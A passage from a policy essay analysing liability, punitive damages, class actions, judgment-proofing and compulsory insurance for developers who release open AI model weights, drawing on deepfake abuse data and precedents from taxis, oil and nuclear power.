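If only some victims win damages, a court could charge the developer more in the cases it does lose. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If H is the harm and p the probability that the injurer has to pay for it, total damages should be

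D = H / p

If an injurer had a one-in-four chance of having to pay for $40,000 of harm, damages would be multiplied by four. It would owe $160,000 when it lost, so its expected payment would be $40,000, the same as the harm. Calandrillo likewise thinks courts are wrong to require morally reprehensible conduct before awarding punitive damages, since an injurer can escape liability by luck.

The multiplier gives strict liability its full effect, including its tendency to block good releases. In the earlier release example, victims of an open model could prove its connection to their harm only a quarter of the time, and the developer published without testing. Multiplying damages by four would make the developer keep the model closed. This raises society's total from zero to $45 million if other people would gain only $20 million from open release, but lowers it from $80 million to $45 million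 if they would gain $100 million. Under negligence, the multiplier applies only to careless developers, so it strengthens the reason to test without discouraging careful release, as long as courts can recognise care.

Courts would also have to estimate p, and small mistakes matter much more when p is low. The table shows the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for if the court's estimate is off by one percentage point.

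| True chance of paying | Correct multiplier | Court's estimate one point too low | Court's estimate one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 102% | 98% |
| 10% | 10 | 111% | 91% |
| 2% | 50 | 200% | 67% |

For small losses, the multiplier can also change the probability it is meant to correct for. Suppose victims of the $200 scam would almost always win, but only 2% of them sue. The formula gives each successful plaintiff $10,000, which is enough to make suing worthwhile. If all million victims then sued, the developer would owe $10 billion for $200 million of harm. The court could send the extra money to the state, but then each victim would again have only $200 to gain, and most would not sue. If nobody sues, a multiplier has no effect.

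A fixed multiplier can leave a developer worse off for making its model easier to trace. If a watermark in the model's images raised p from 2% to 10% and courts kept multiplying by 50, the developer's expected payment would rise from the full harm to five times the harm. The constitutional limit on extra damages, about ten times ordinary compensation, also caps the total at about eleven times the harm, which is too little when p is below about 9%.

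### How much of this harm comes from open models?

Fraud and impersonation fit the scam example well, since a message or a cloned voice usually carries no sign of the model that produced it. Sexual images made without consent are easier to study because people post them and share the tools for making them. The harm to each victim is often grave, but a claim may still be worth little because, as Shavell points out, difficulty in proving the cause lowers its expected value.

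Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models on the sharing site Civitai that users had adapted to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Making such a model could take as few as 20 photographs and as little as 15 minutes. In a smaller set that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the models depicted women. The download count is evidence of how easily people can get these tools, but it doesn't measure how many sexual images they made, because the models run on users' own computers.

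*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found 24,105 sexual deepfakes on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. The Stable Diffusion family of open models had produced about 42% of the images, according to a commercial detector, and the open model Wan 66.5% of the videos. Almost 56% of the items depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that increase is because a site used in the earlier research allowed only deepfakes of celebrities.

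Closed models cause this harm too. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. One poorly guarded closed service can therefore cause harm on a large scale, and the 4chan figures are weak evidence of how much of the total comes from open models.

Precautions by developers seem to matter. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual material out of DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model closed, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a filter that users could switch off, and people soon adapted the model to make such images. The comparison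 can't separate the effect of filtering the training data from the effect of closed access, but developers who release open weights can also filter their training data.

### Class actions, statutory damages and fines

A class action combines many people's claims into one lawsuit. In the scam example, we assume the lawyers would spend $6 million on the case, have a 25% chance of winning and keep 30% of the award. We also assume statutory damages of $1,000 per victim, an amount fixed in advance by law so that victims needn't prove what they lost. A regulator has a 10% chance of winning a fine. The table shows what the developer expects to pay under strict liability, in millions of dollars, excluding its own legal fees.

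| Who brings the claim | Without the precaution | With the precaution, including its $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim separately | 0 | 10 |
| Class action for actual losses | 50 | 10 |
| Class action for statutory damages | 250 | 35 |
| Regulator, fine equal to the harm | 20 | 12 |
| Regulator, fine capped at $50 million | 5 | 12 |

A class action for actual losses gives the developer a good reason to take the $10 million precaution. The $20 million of harm that remains is too small to attract a lawyer, so the developer pays nothing for it. But the developer can avoid a suit just by keeping total losses below $80 million, because below that point the lawyers' expected share doesn't cover their costs. If a $3 million precaution would cut the harm to $75 million, the developer would choose it over the $10 million one, and society would bear a total cost of $78 million instead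 of $30 million.

Statutory damages make claims worth bringing, but they can be far too high in a class action. The $1,000 award is five times each victim's loss, so it would be the right amount if victims won one time in five. If a class was almost certain to win, the developer would owe $1 billion for $200 million of harm. Even if the class had only a 25% chance of winning, a developer that stood to gain $30 million from publishing would withhold the weights, because careful release would cost it $35 million.

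A California lawsuit is testing these tools on open weights. In July 2026, plaintiffs suing SpaceXAI over sexual images of them as children added Stability AI as a defendant. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), their complaint alleges that an app on one perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's models. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, wants to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images with such apps. Each class member would have to connect an image to an app and the app to a model, which is harder than showing that an image came from Grok. Many victims may not know that the images exist.

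The plaintiffs also rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets people who suffered certain sexual crimes as children claim $150,000 without proving their losses. At that amount, a 1-in-30 chance of winning would cover the $5,000 cost of starting a claim. A developer would owe ten thousand successful class members $1.5 billion, which could bankrupt a small company. However, it is unclear whether publishing a model can count as one of the crimes the statute covers. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, but that bill is aimed mainly at people who make or share the images, so it would add little to the expected costs of whoever released the weights.

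A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to find a lawyer, and can base a penalty on the total harm. In the table, even a 10% chance of a fine equal to the harm makes the precaution worthwhile, but the capped fine does not. Regulators can also order a company to stop. Michigan Public reports that countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom investigated SpaceXAI and temporarily banned its tools. A ban can't reach weights that people have already downloaded, so the size of the penalty matters more when a company has published its weights.

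Enforcing the law against companies further downstream may be cheaper. Minnesota has banned "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic images of children, but tens of thousands depicting adults. Part of the difference may be due to criminal law, which is much stricter about sexual images of children, but Civitai had also publicly committed to keeping such models off the site. Such enforcement can reduce the harm while leaving the original developer's expected costs close to zero.

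### Which precautions would a developer buy?

Suppose a developer is considering two precautions that cost $2 million each. The first would cut the chance of a $1 billion attack on a group of hospitals from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm. The second would prevent $50 million of small frauds. If the hospitals could sue and collect, but the fraud victims would never sue, the first precaution would save the developer $5 million in expected damages and the second would save it nothing. The developer would pay for only the first, although the second would prevent ten times as much harm.

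Liability also deters less once a harm exceeds what the developer can pay. It therefore deters mid-sized losses most, since these are large enough to interest a lawyer but small enough for the developer to cover. Proposals aimed at catastrophes, such as the Future of Life Institute's model bill with its $1 billion threshold, would not help the fraud victims.

Reputation has the opposite effect, because sexual images of schoolchildren embarrass a company immediately, while a rare catastrophe may never happen. Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and some users complained of censorship. That version was much less popular than the ones before and after it, according to research that Michigan Public describes, though it also differed from them in other ways. The plaintiffs allege that the company then weakened its safeguards to win users back.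 CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* gives the same account. Stability AI says that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". If the allegation is true, the company lost users because of the filter and saved little or nothing in expected damages.

This tilt matters less when the same precaution works against both large harms and small, scattered ones. Testing a language model for hacking ability, for example, may help protect both hospitals and fraud victims. But removing sexual images from an image model's training data does nothing to stop hackers, and the model's developer may face few large claims. Unless class actions or regulators can reach that developer, liability gives it almost no reason to pay for removing the images.

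## Can developers arrange matters so that suing them is pointless?

Businesses can deliberately make themselves unable to pay damages, a problem that *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) introduces with the example of New York taxis. In the 1990s, accidents involving the city's taxis and other hired cars rose by 41%, and many victims who won in court collected very little. A cab company's main asset was its medallion, a city licence worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against it that almost no value was left for victims to seize. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three cabs each.

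A young company may be judgment-proof just because it has never had much money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds it entirely plausible that many AI start-ups could not meet a sudden $20 billion liability, but very implausible that the big companies in the S&P 100 could not. Liability should therefore influence the big companies more, but they also have more to gain from shielding their assets from victims' claims.

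### Why stricter liability rewards looking poor

In Che and Spier's simplified example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 by operating the cab. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Taking care takes $18 worth of effort and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, a victim can take only the $200 of earnings. Care then saves the entrepreneur $20 on average, which is more than the $18 of effort, so the entrepreneur takes care.

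But the entrepreneur could borrow another $200 against the earnings and spend it at once. The lender would then have first claim on everything the business owns, and a victim would get nothing, so taking care would save the entrepreneur nothing. The entrepreneur would end up with $200, compared with an average of $162 from borrowing less and taking care. In the general model, an unregulated business borrows up to its full value and takes no care, even if it could otherwise have paid for any harm it caused. Che and Spier add that larger damages make this borrowing more tempting, because a solvent business then has more to lose.

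An AI developer has a similar incentive. In the earlier worked example, open release would earn the developer $60 million and closed access $40 million. If the developer could publish through an arrangement that shielded it from every claim, it would skip testing and keep the $60 million, less whatever the arrangement cost in legal fees, reputation and lost business. The table shows the most it would pay for that protection, in millions of dollars.

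| Liability rule | Best payoff without the arrangement | Most it would pay for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 60 | 0 |
| Negligence, precautions only | 50 | 10 |
| Strict liability | 35 | 25 |
| Strict liability, damages doubled | 30 | 30 |

Under negligence, the arrangement would save the developer only the $10 million cost of testing. Doubling the damages would not change that.

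A developer that evades strict liability releases the weights openly and skips testing, just as it would with no liability. On the earlier figures, this is better for society than closed access when the model's outside benefits are very large and worse when they are small. In both cases, testing would have made the release better.

### What the arrangement could look like for weights

A developer could set up a separate company that publishes the weights and owns little else. Che and Spier note that their model also covers a parent company that owns the valuable assets and rents them to a subsidiary that carries out the risky activity. A cab company needs its medallion for as long as it operates, but a publisher of weights needs almost no assets after release, and the weights have little resale value because anyone can download them. The parent keeps most of the reputation and revenue if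 customers know who is behind the model. But that connection also helps a victim argue that the parent controlled the subsidiary, and a parent that trained the model might be liable for its own negligence.

Giving the weights to a nonprofit could improve the developer's reputation, and lawmakers tend to treat non-commercial publishers leniently, as the European exemption shows. But the developer would lose control of later versions and any income from licensing them. Releasing the weights through a foreign affiliate forces victims to sue in another country, but this gives little protection to a parent company with customers and offices where the victims live, because a court there can seize the parent's assets if it holds the parent responsible.

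A company that uploads the weights anonymously gets more protection but gives up most of what it hopes to gain by publishing, such as recruits, cloud customers and credit for the work. If anonymity reduced the developer's earnings from $60 million to $10 million, the developer would prefer closed access even under strict liability. Anonymity might still suit a company that mainly wanted to hurt a rival, but few organisations can train a frontier model, so suspicion would quickly fall on them.

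Staying anonymous is much easier for someone who only adapts a model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, cost about $5 million to train, while the "uncensored" version they made from it cost about $200. They thought that under the EU's AI Act, as proposed at the time, the unknown person who made such a version would be liable for a resulting pandemic and Meta probably would not. If only the last person to alter a model is liable, the original developer gets much of the protection of a shell company without having to set one up.

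A developer could also let its weights leak and claim they were stolen. It would look unable to guard its secrets, a serious problem for a company that handles customers' data, and copies of the model would compete with its paid service. Everyone who knew would have to keep quiet, and if anyone talked, a jury would have good reason to award punitive damages.

Neglect seems more likely than a conspiracy. A developer that isn't liable for harm done with stolen weights has a financial reason to buy only the security that protects its own business. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded companies on the promises they had made. The average score for securing weights was 22.9%, the lowest for any promise, and eleven companies scored zero. But the grades depend on what companies disclose, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures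 secret.

### Has a developer ever leaked its own model?

Model weights have leaked before. In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing and making images, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept spreading. In January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model.

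No public evidence shows that a developer arranged any of these leaks. Meta benefited from the LLaMA leak because programmers built tools around the model, but a company can benefit from a leak it didn't cause. Meta published Llama 2 under its own name that July, so it evidently saw no need to disguise an open release. The Miqu leak, and probably the LLaMA one, came through outsiders the developers had trusted with copies, which suggests that weak control over access is a more pressing problem than staged leaks.

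### Evidence from other industries

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that the plant polluted the air and a nearby river. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the firm $3.8 million, but by then it was worth only $32.

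Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tried to measure how common such arrangements were. They studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, which gives a company time to move its assets. Using regressions on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. They concluded that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. However, they inferred the motive from the pattern of entry, and anything else that favoured small firms in the same sectors could have produced a similar pattern.

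In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin used reports of toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, when many states adopted strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt it. After allowing for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less serious. They also found signs that companies had moved riskier work to smaller firms, though another version of the paper adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Strict liability thus seems to have reduced harm despite some evasion.

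The oil industry provides a counterexample. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress raised liability for spills the next year, and most coastal states set no limit on liability. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the largest oil companies then carried more of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States, although shipowners had warned that responsible companies would leave the trade to operators with old ships and few assets. The share carried by about 20 of the largest companies rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and was about two-thirds from 1992 to 1996.

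Brooks explains this with an example in which a company can ship its own oil or hire a contractor too poor to pay for a whole spill. The company makes an expected profit of 79 by shipping carefully. Hiring the contractor brings the two a joint profit of 86, because the contractor takes less care and victims bear part of the harm. But a court might make the company pay what the contractor can't. If the chance of this is above 70%, the company does better to ship its own oil.

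When the harm from a spill doubles, a chance above 57% that courts will look beyond the contractor is enough to deter evasion. On the same figures, doubling the harm makes the contractor more attractive if that chance is below 50%. Larger damages therefore encourage evasion when courts rarely look beyond the contractor and discourage it when they usually do.

Brooks counted subsidiaries as part of the large oil companies, but many of these companies had shielded some of their assets by moving their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's became Sea-River, although Exxon denied that it had changed the name to avoid liability.

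*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides the best evidence of what happens when a parent company gains protection from a subsidiary's liabilities. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court limited when a parent must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site. The parent would be liable as the site's operator only if it had operated the site directly. Before the ruling, some regional appeals courts had held parents liable if they were able to control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrow test. Akey and Appel compared how pollution changed in the two groups of regions, using data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies.

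Plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% over five years, relative to other plants. They didn't produce noticeably more, but they made 15% to 17% fewer of the production changes that reduce pollution. The effects appeared mainly in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as the theory predicts. The increase is fairly modest, perhaps because other environmental rules still applied to the plants. A developer that tests its models only because it fears liability might cut back much more.

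The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a study that found toxic emissions were 39% higher with each extra layer of companies in a corporate group. This evidence is weaker, because a group may put its dirtiest operations in a lower layer for reasons other than avoiding liability.

### Removing the reward

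Lawmakers could make controlling companies liable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cover any company with day-to-day managerial authority over a frontier developer's work on training, evaluating or releasing AI models. It would also cover every frontier developer that contributed to a model, so a rich company could not escape liability by training a model and giving it to a shell company to publish.

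However, a test based on daily control rewards a parent for staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. Brooks describes a case in which a court treated the safety manuals that Standard Oil gave its contractors as evidence of control. A parent that feared such a ruling might withhold expertise that would make a release safer. Making every majority owner liable would avoid this problem, but a company could still fund a nominally independent nonprofit. The bill also exempts accredited universities that no developer manages, so a company might pay one to train and publish a model.

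To deal with leaks, Gopal and colleagues propose making developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes whether they published the weights, lost them by accident or failed to stop an insider or outsider from stealing them. A developer would then gain nothing by disguising a release as a theft, and victims would not have to prove which had happened.

Such a rule would also encourage better security. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $100 million in lost business and do $400 million of harm to other people, and that spending $10 million on security would cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 4%. Without liability, the security would save the developer only $6 million on average, so the developer wouldn't buy it. If the developer were liable for the harm to others, the average saving would rise to $30 million, and the security would be worth buying.

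The drawback is that even a developer with excellent security would have to pay if a foreign intelligence service breached it. A negligence rule would spare that developer, and courts could probably judge security more easily than a release decision, because they could compare the developer's security measures with industry practice. But under that rule, a developer with adequate security could gain by staging a leak.

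Lawmakers could also make lenders pay any damages a developer cannot, or give victims first claim on the developer's assets. In Che and Spier's taxi example, both can backfire because the lender charges more interest to cover its risk, which leaves the entrepreneur with less to lose in an accident.

| Rule | Entrepreneur's loss in an accident | Expected saving from care | Takes care costing $18? | Victim receives |
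|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender paid first, $300 loan | $200 | $20.00 | Yes | $200 |
| Lender paid first, $500 loan | $0 | $0 | No | $0 |
| Victim paid first | $167 | $16.70 | No | $500 |
| Lender pays any shortfall | $111 | $11.10 | No | $1,000 |

Che and Spier propose paying the lender first, but only up to the amount the business needs, here $300, and paying the victim before any further loans are repaid. Borrowing more would then shield no money from the victim, so the entrepreneur would borrow only $300 and take care. However, the victim would receive only $200, so the rule that produces the most care leaves most of the harm uncompensated.

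These results assume that lenders can't observe how much care the entrepreneur takes. If they can, making them fully liable works best, because they will insist on proper care. Che and Spier reason similarly that making shareholders liable may help if they have real influence over the business but weakens its incentives if they are passive. A cloud company with a large stake in an AI developer might be able to demand test results and a say in releases, while a pension fund with a few shares could not. The model bill excludes lenders and passive investors, which fits this reasoning fairly well. But influential investors who had to pay for a model's harms might press the developer to keep useful weights closed, as the competitors in Friedman's scheme might.

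## Would compulsory insurance restore the incentive?

A developer with $5 billion has little reason to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe, because it could never pay for most of the harm. If the law required it to buy insurance before publishing a model's weights, an insurer would owe part of the damages and would charge the developer a premium for that risk in advance, whether or not anything went wrong. If careful testing lowered the premium, the developer would have a reason to test carefully.

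In the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophe was 2% with no safety regime, 1% with a $10 million regime, 0.5% with a $50 million regime and 0.1% with a $200 million regime. Suppose the developer must buy $20 billion of insurance, which pays victims before they can claim against the developer's own $5 billion in assets. A fair premium is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by $20 billion. The table shows the sum of the developer's safety spending, its premium and the expected loss of its own assets, in millions of dollars.

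| Safety regime | No insurance | Premium follows care | Flat premium of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| $10 million | 60 | 260 | 260 |
| $50 million | 75 | 175 | 275 |
| $200 million | 205 | 225 | 405 |

Without insurance, the developer chooses the $10 million regime. If the premium depends on the level of care, the developer chooses the $50 million regime, which cuts the expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. It would choose the $200 million regime, which is best for society, only if its cover exceeded $32.5 billion. In the last column, the insurer can't tell how careful the developer is, so it always charges the same premium. The developer then chooses the $10 million regime again, and the premium's only effect is to make it less likely to publish.

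Insurance can also reduce care, a problem called moral hazard. If the law capped the developer's liability at the $20 billion its policy covers, a catastrophe would cost the developer nothing. If its premium were also flat, the developer would spend nothing on safety.

### Can insurers handle an irreversible release?

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but few such records exist for frontier models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few insurers might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a premium of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 6%, the developer's $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion, twelve times the fair premium under the $50 million regime. Most of that premium would be a charge for the insurer's uncertainty.

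Losses from open weights may also occur at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will very rarely pay more than $200 million. If one widely copied model can trigger every claim at once, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. It must then hold far more capital, and it will raise premiums to cover the cost.

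Insurers have coped with some rare disasters. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the long business closures during the coronavirus pandemic. An insurer can at least imagine criminals using an open model to hack hospitals, but will find it harder to price an ability that users discover a year after release.

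Care is easier to observe, and openness may help. A publisher of weights takes nearly all its precautions before release, so an inspector can check the data filtering and the tests in one visit, while a closed developer's care includes monitoring that continues for as long as the service runs. But the insurer of a closed service can also see how much misuse occurs and raise the premium or demand changes. The insurer of published weights can't see how people use them, and raising the premium after the first attack would be too late to change the release.

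The hardest condition to meet is that the cover must still exist when victims claim. Many liability policies last a year and pay only for claims made during that year, so a developer could buy one, release the weights, and let it lapse. A regulator could respond by ordering a closed service to stop, but stopping the developer's business would not remove copies of open weights. Other policies pay for any incident that occurs during the policy year, even if the claim comes decades later. With open weights, a policy for the year of release would cover an attack in year four only if it defined the incident as the release rather than the attack.

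A compulsory scheme would therefore have to make developers buy many years of cover before release. Insurers dislike such commitments, partly because asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to very expensive lawsuits decades later.

Even perfect insurance would not fix every weakness of liability. An insurer pays what courts award, so its premium doesn't reflect harm that victims can't prove or don't sue over. If victims could trace only a quarter of the harm to the model, a fair premium would reflect only a quarter of it.

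### What the market covers

Insurers can now more easily exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover. Berkley, AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

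A policy without such an exclusion might still pay some claims over open weights. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, and brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so some of the worst cyberattacks would not be covered. Policies also cap the payment for any single event. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, or 1.5% of the $20 billion in the example, although accounts of the amount differed.

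Some insurers have instead begun to cover AI risk. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Munich Re sells similar guarantees, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits. These products suit a known system that a business runs for a known purpose, because the insurer can test it first, but they are a poor fit for a publisher whose model strangers have altered and used for crime. A law requiring cover for open release therefore could not simply rely on an existing market.

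### Insurance as a condition of release

Gopal and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for anyone who releases the weights of a frontier model. Legislators would define a catastrophe by deaths, economic damage or both. The insurance would have to cover developers' liability for such catastrophes, including those their weights contributed to only indirectly. Anyone who released weights without it would face severe criminal penalties.

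The premium would depend on the model's capabilities, at first mainly in biology. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Insurers charge more when they are uncertain, so developers would hire good outside evaluators. The government would not have to choose the tests, an advantage when the best tests change every few months.

Compulsory insurance might overcome developers' reluctance to test, but insurers can be reluctant too. In the earlier testing example, a fair premium for the untested model would be $6 million. Testing, any repair and the premium afterwards would cost $9.4 million on average, because the test records would help victims win. The developer would therefore test only if the insurer added more than $3.4 million to the untested premium for uncertainty. Gopal and colleagues also want liability to require evidence that the risk was known, which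 would give developers even more reason not to test. Requiring an evaluation would be safer than relying on the premium.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, whether or not they publish weights. The insurance would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, so only the developer could owe damages.

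The cap makes insurance possible and affordable. Trout argues that it need not weaken incentives if it is well above what developers could pay on their own, since bankruptcy already limits what they pay. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to greater care. He also defends the cap as a way to avoid discouraging technology that benefits other people. But it is a crude subsidy for those benefits, because it helps useful and useless models equally if they carry the same risks.

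Exclusive liability saves legal costs and stops insurers from having to cover the same disaster separately for each company involved. It makes most sense when the developer controls the risk. With open weights, someone else may strip out the safeguards, and a cloud company may knowingly host the result. If neither could owe damages, both would have less reason to be careful. An exclusive rule for open weights would need exceptions for people who deliberately make a model more dangerous, though these would bring back some of the litigation the rule was meant to avoid.

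### The nuclear precedent

Trout takes nuclear power as the model. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and capped liability. Private insurers initially supplied $60 million of cover for each accident, and the government promised another $500 million.

Today the operator of a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The operator's cover pays even if a supplier was at fault, so suppliers don't need to buy the same protection.

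American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium for its engineering record. The industry also has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator warnings that had been ignored. Operators have good reason to accept this oversight because each must help pay for the others' accidents.

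Insurance's contribution to the nuclear industry's safety is hard to isolate because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects every plant. The insured sums are also small compared with the largest possible losses, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion.

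Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and they think AI companies should similarly be liable for misuse of their models. But an operator can guard its plant and a regulator can shut it down, while no one can secure or withdraw a model's weights once they are public. The second layer of cover also depends on a stable group of companies that will still have income after the accident. Electricity companies sell something people need every day, but a developer that gives its model away may have no income to contribute.

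### When do insurers reduce risk?

Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more cautious about insurers in general. A liability insurer saves money by preventing either the harm or the successful claim, so some insurers have developed crash tests for cars and enforced safety codes, while others have helped clients hide damaging information. Trout concludes that insurers work hardest to prevent harm when a few large policies expose them to catastrophic losses. They do less to prevent frequent small accidents, where they can wait for claims and adjust their prices.

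On this reasoning, a law requiring many AI companies to carry $100 million of general cover would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes from these policies, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries (captives). Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and ban them from using captives to provide it. Private insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they failed to form one, the government would make insurers pool the risk.

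Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from wider use of AI insurance, though it did not fund the article. He no longer thinks developers' limited assets are the main problem, partly because the largest companies could easily pay $20 billion. He worries more about overconfident founders and the race for market share. An insurer that doesn't share the founders' optimism can correct it by charging for risks they dismiss. Such pricing would help with the optimistic developer in the staged-release example.

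Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can judge one AI company's safety against another's. Trout accepts much of this but argues that a premium based on crude measures, such as the size of a company's operations, can still discourage excessive activity. This defence is worrying for open weights because a crude premium, like the flat premium in the table, discourages useful releases as well as dangerous ones.

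A mutual insurer would understand the technology better, but its owners might include closed developers that compete with the developer seeking cover. They could demand a high premium to protect themselves from losses or to keep a free rival model off the market, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason applied. A regulator would need to review the premium or let the developer appeal.

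Trout finds that insurance works best with strict liability. Under negligence, an insurer that dominates the market may prefer to keep industry standards low, because better safety techniques would make it easier to find its customers negligent. That is a problem for open release, because strict liability gives the developer no credit for benefits to others. Without insurance, our developer published the weights because open release earned it $100 million more than closed access, which exceeded its expected costs. A premium that depends on the developer's care raises those costs to $175 million, so the developer keeps the model closed. Society loses from the change if the uninsured release would have brought other people more than about $1.9 billion in benefits.

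### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

Oil and gas producers must plug their wells when production ends because unplugged wells may leak. A small producer can avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to provide financial assurance, such as a bond from a private company that would pay if the producer didn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of this coverage depended on the producer's finances and safety record.

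Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure what happens when it becomes harder for firms to escape liability. The bond requirement took effect for each producer when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Texas had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet. He also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana.

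The table gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, from Boomhower's online appendix. Each year begins in March.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The bond drove out the small producers with the worst environmental records and hardly affected large producers. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5%, but most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. In the year of the change, the smaller producers' best sites changed hands about three times as often as usual.

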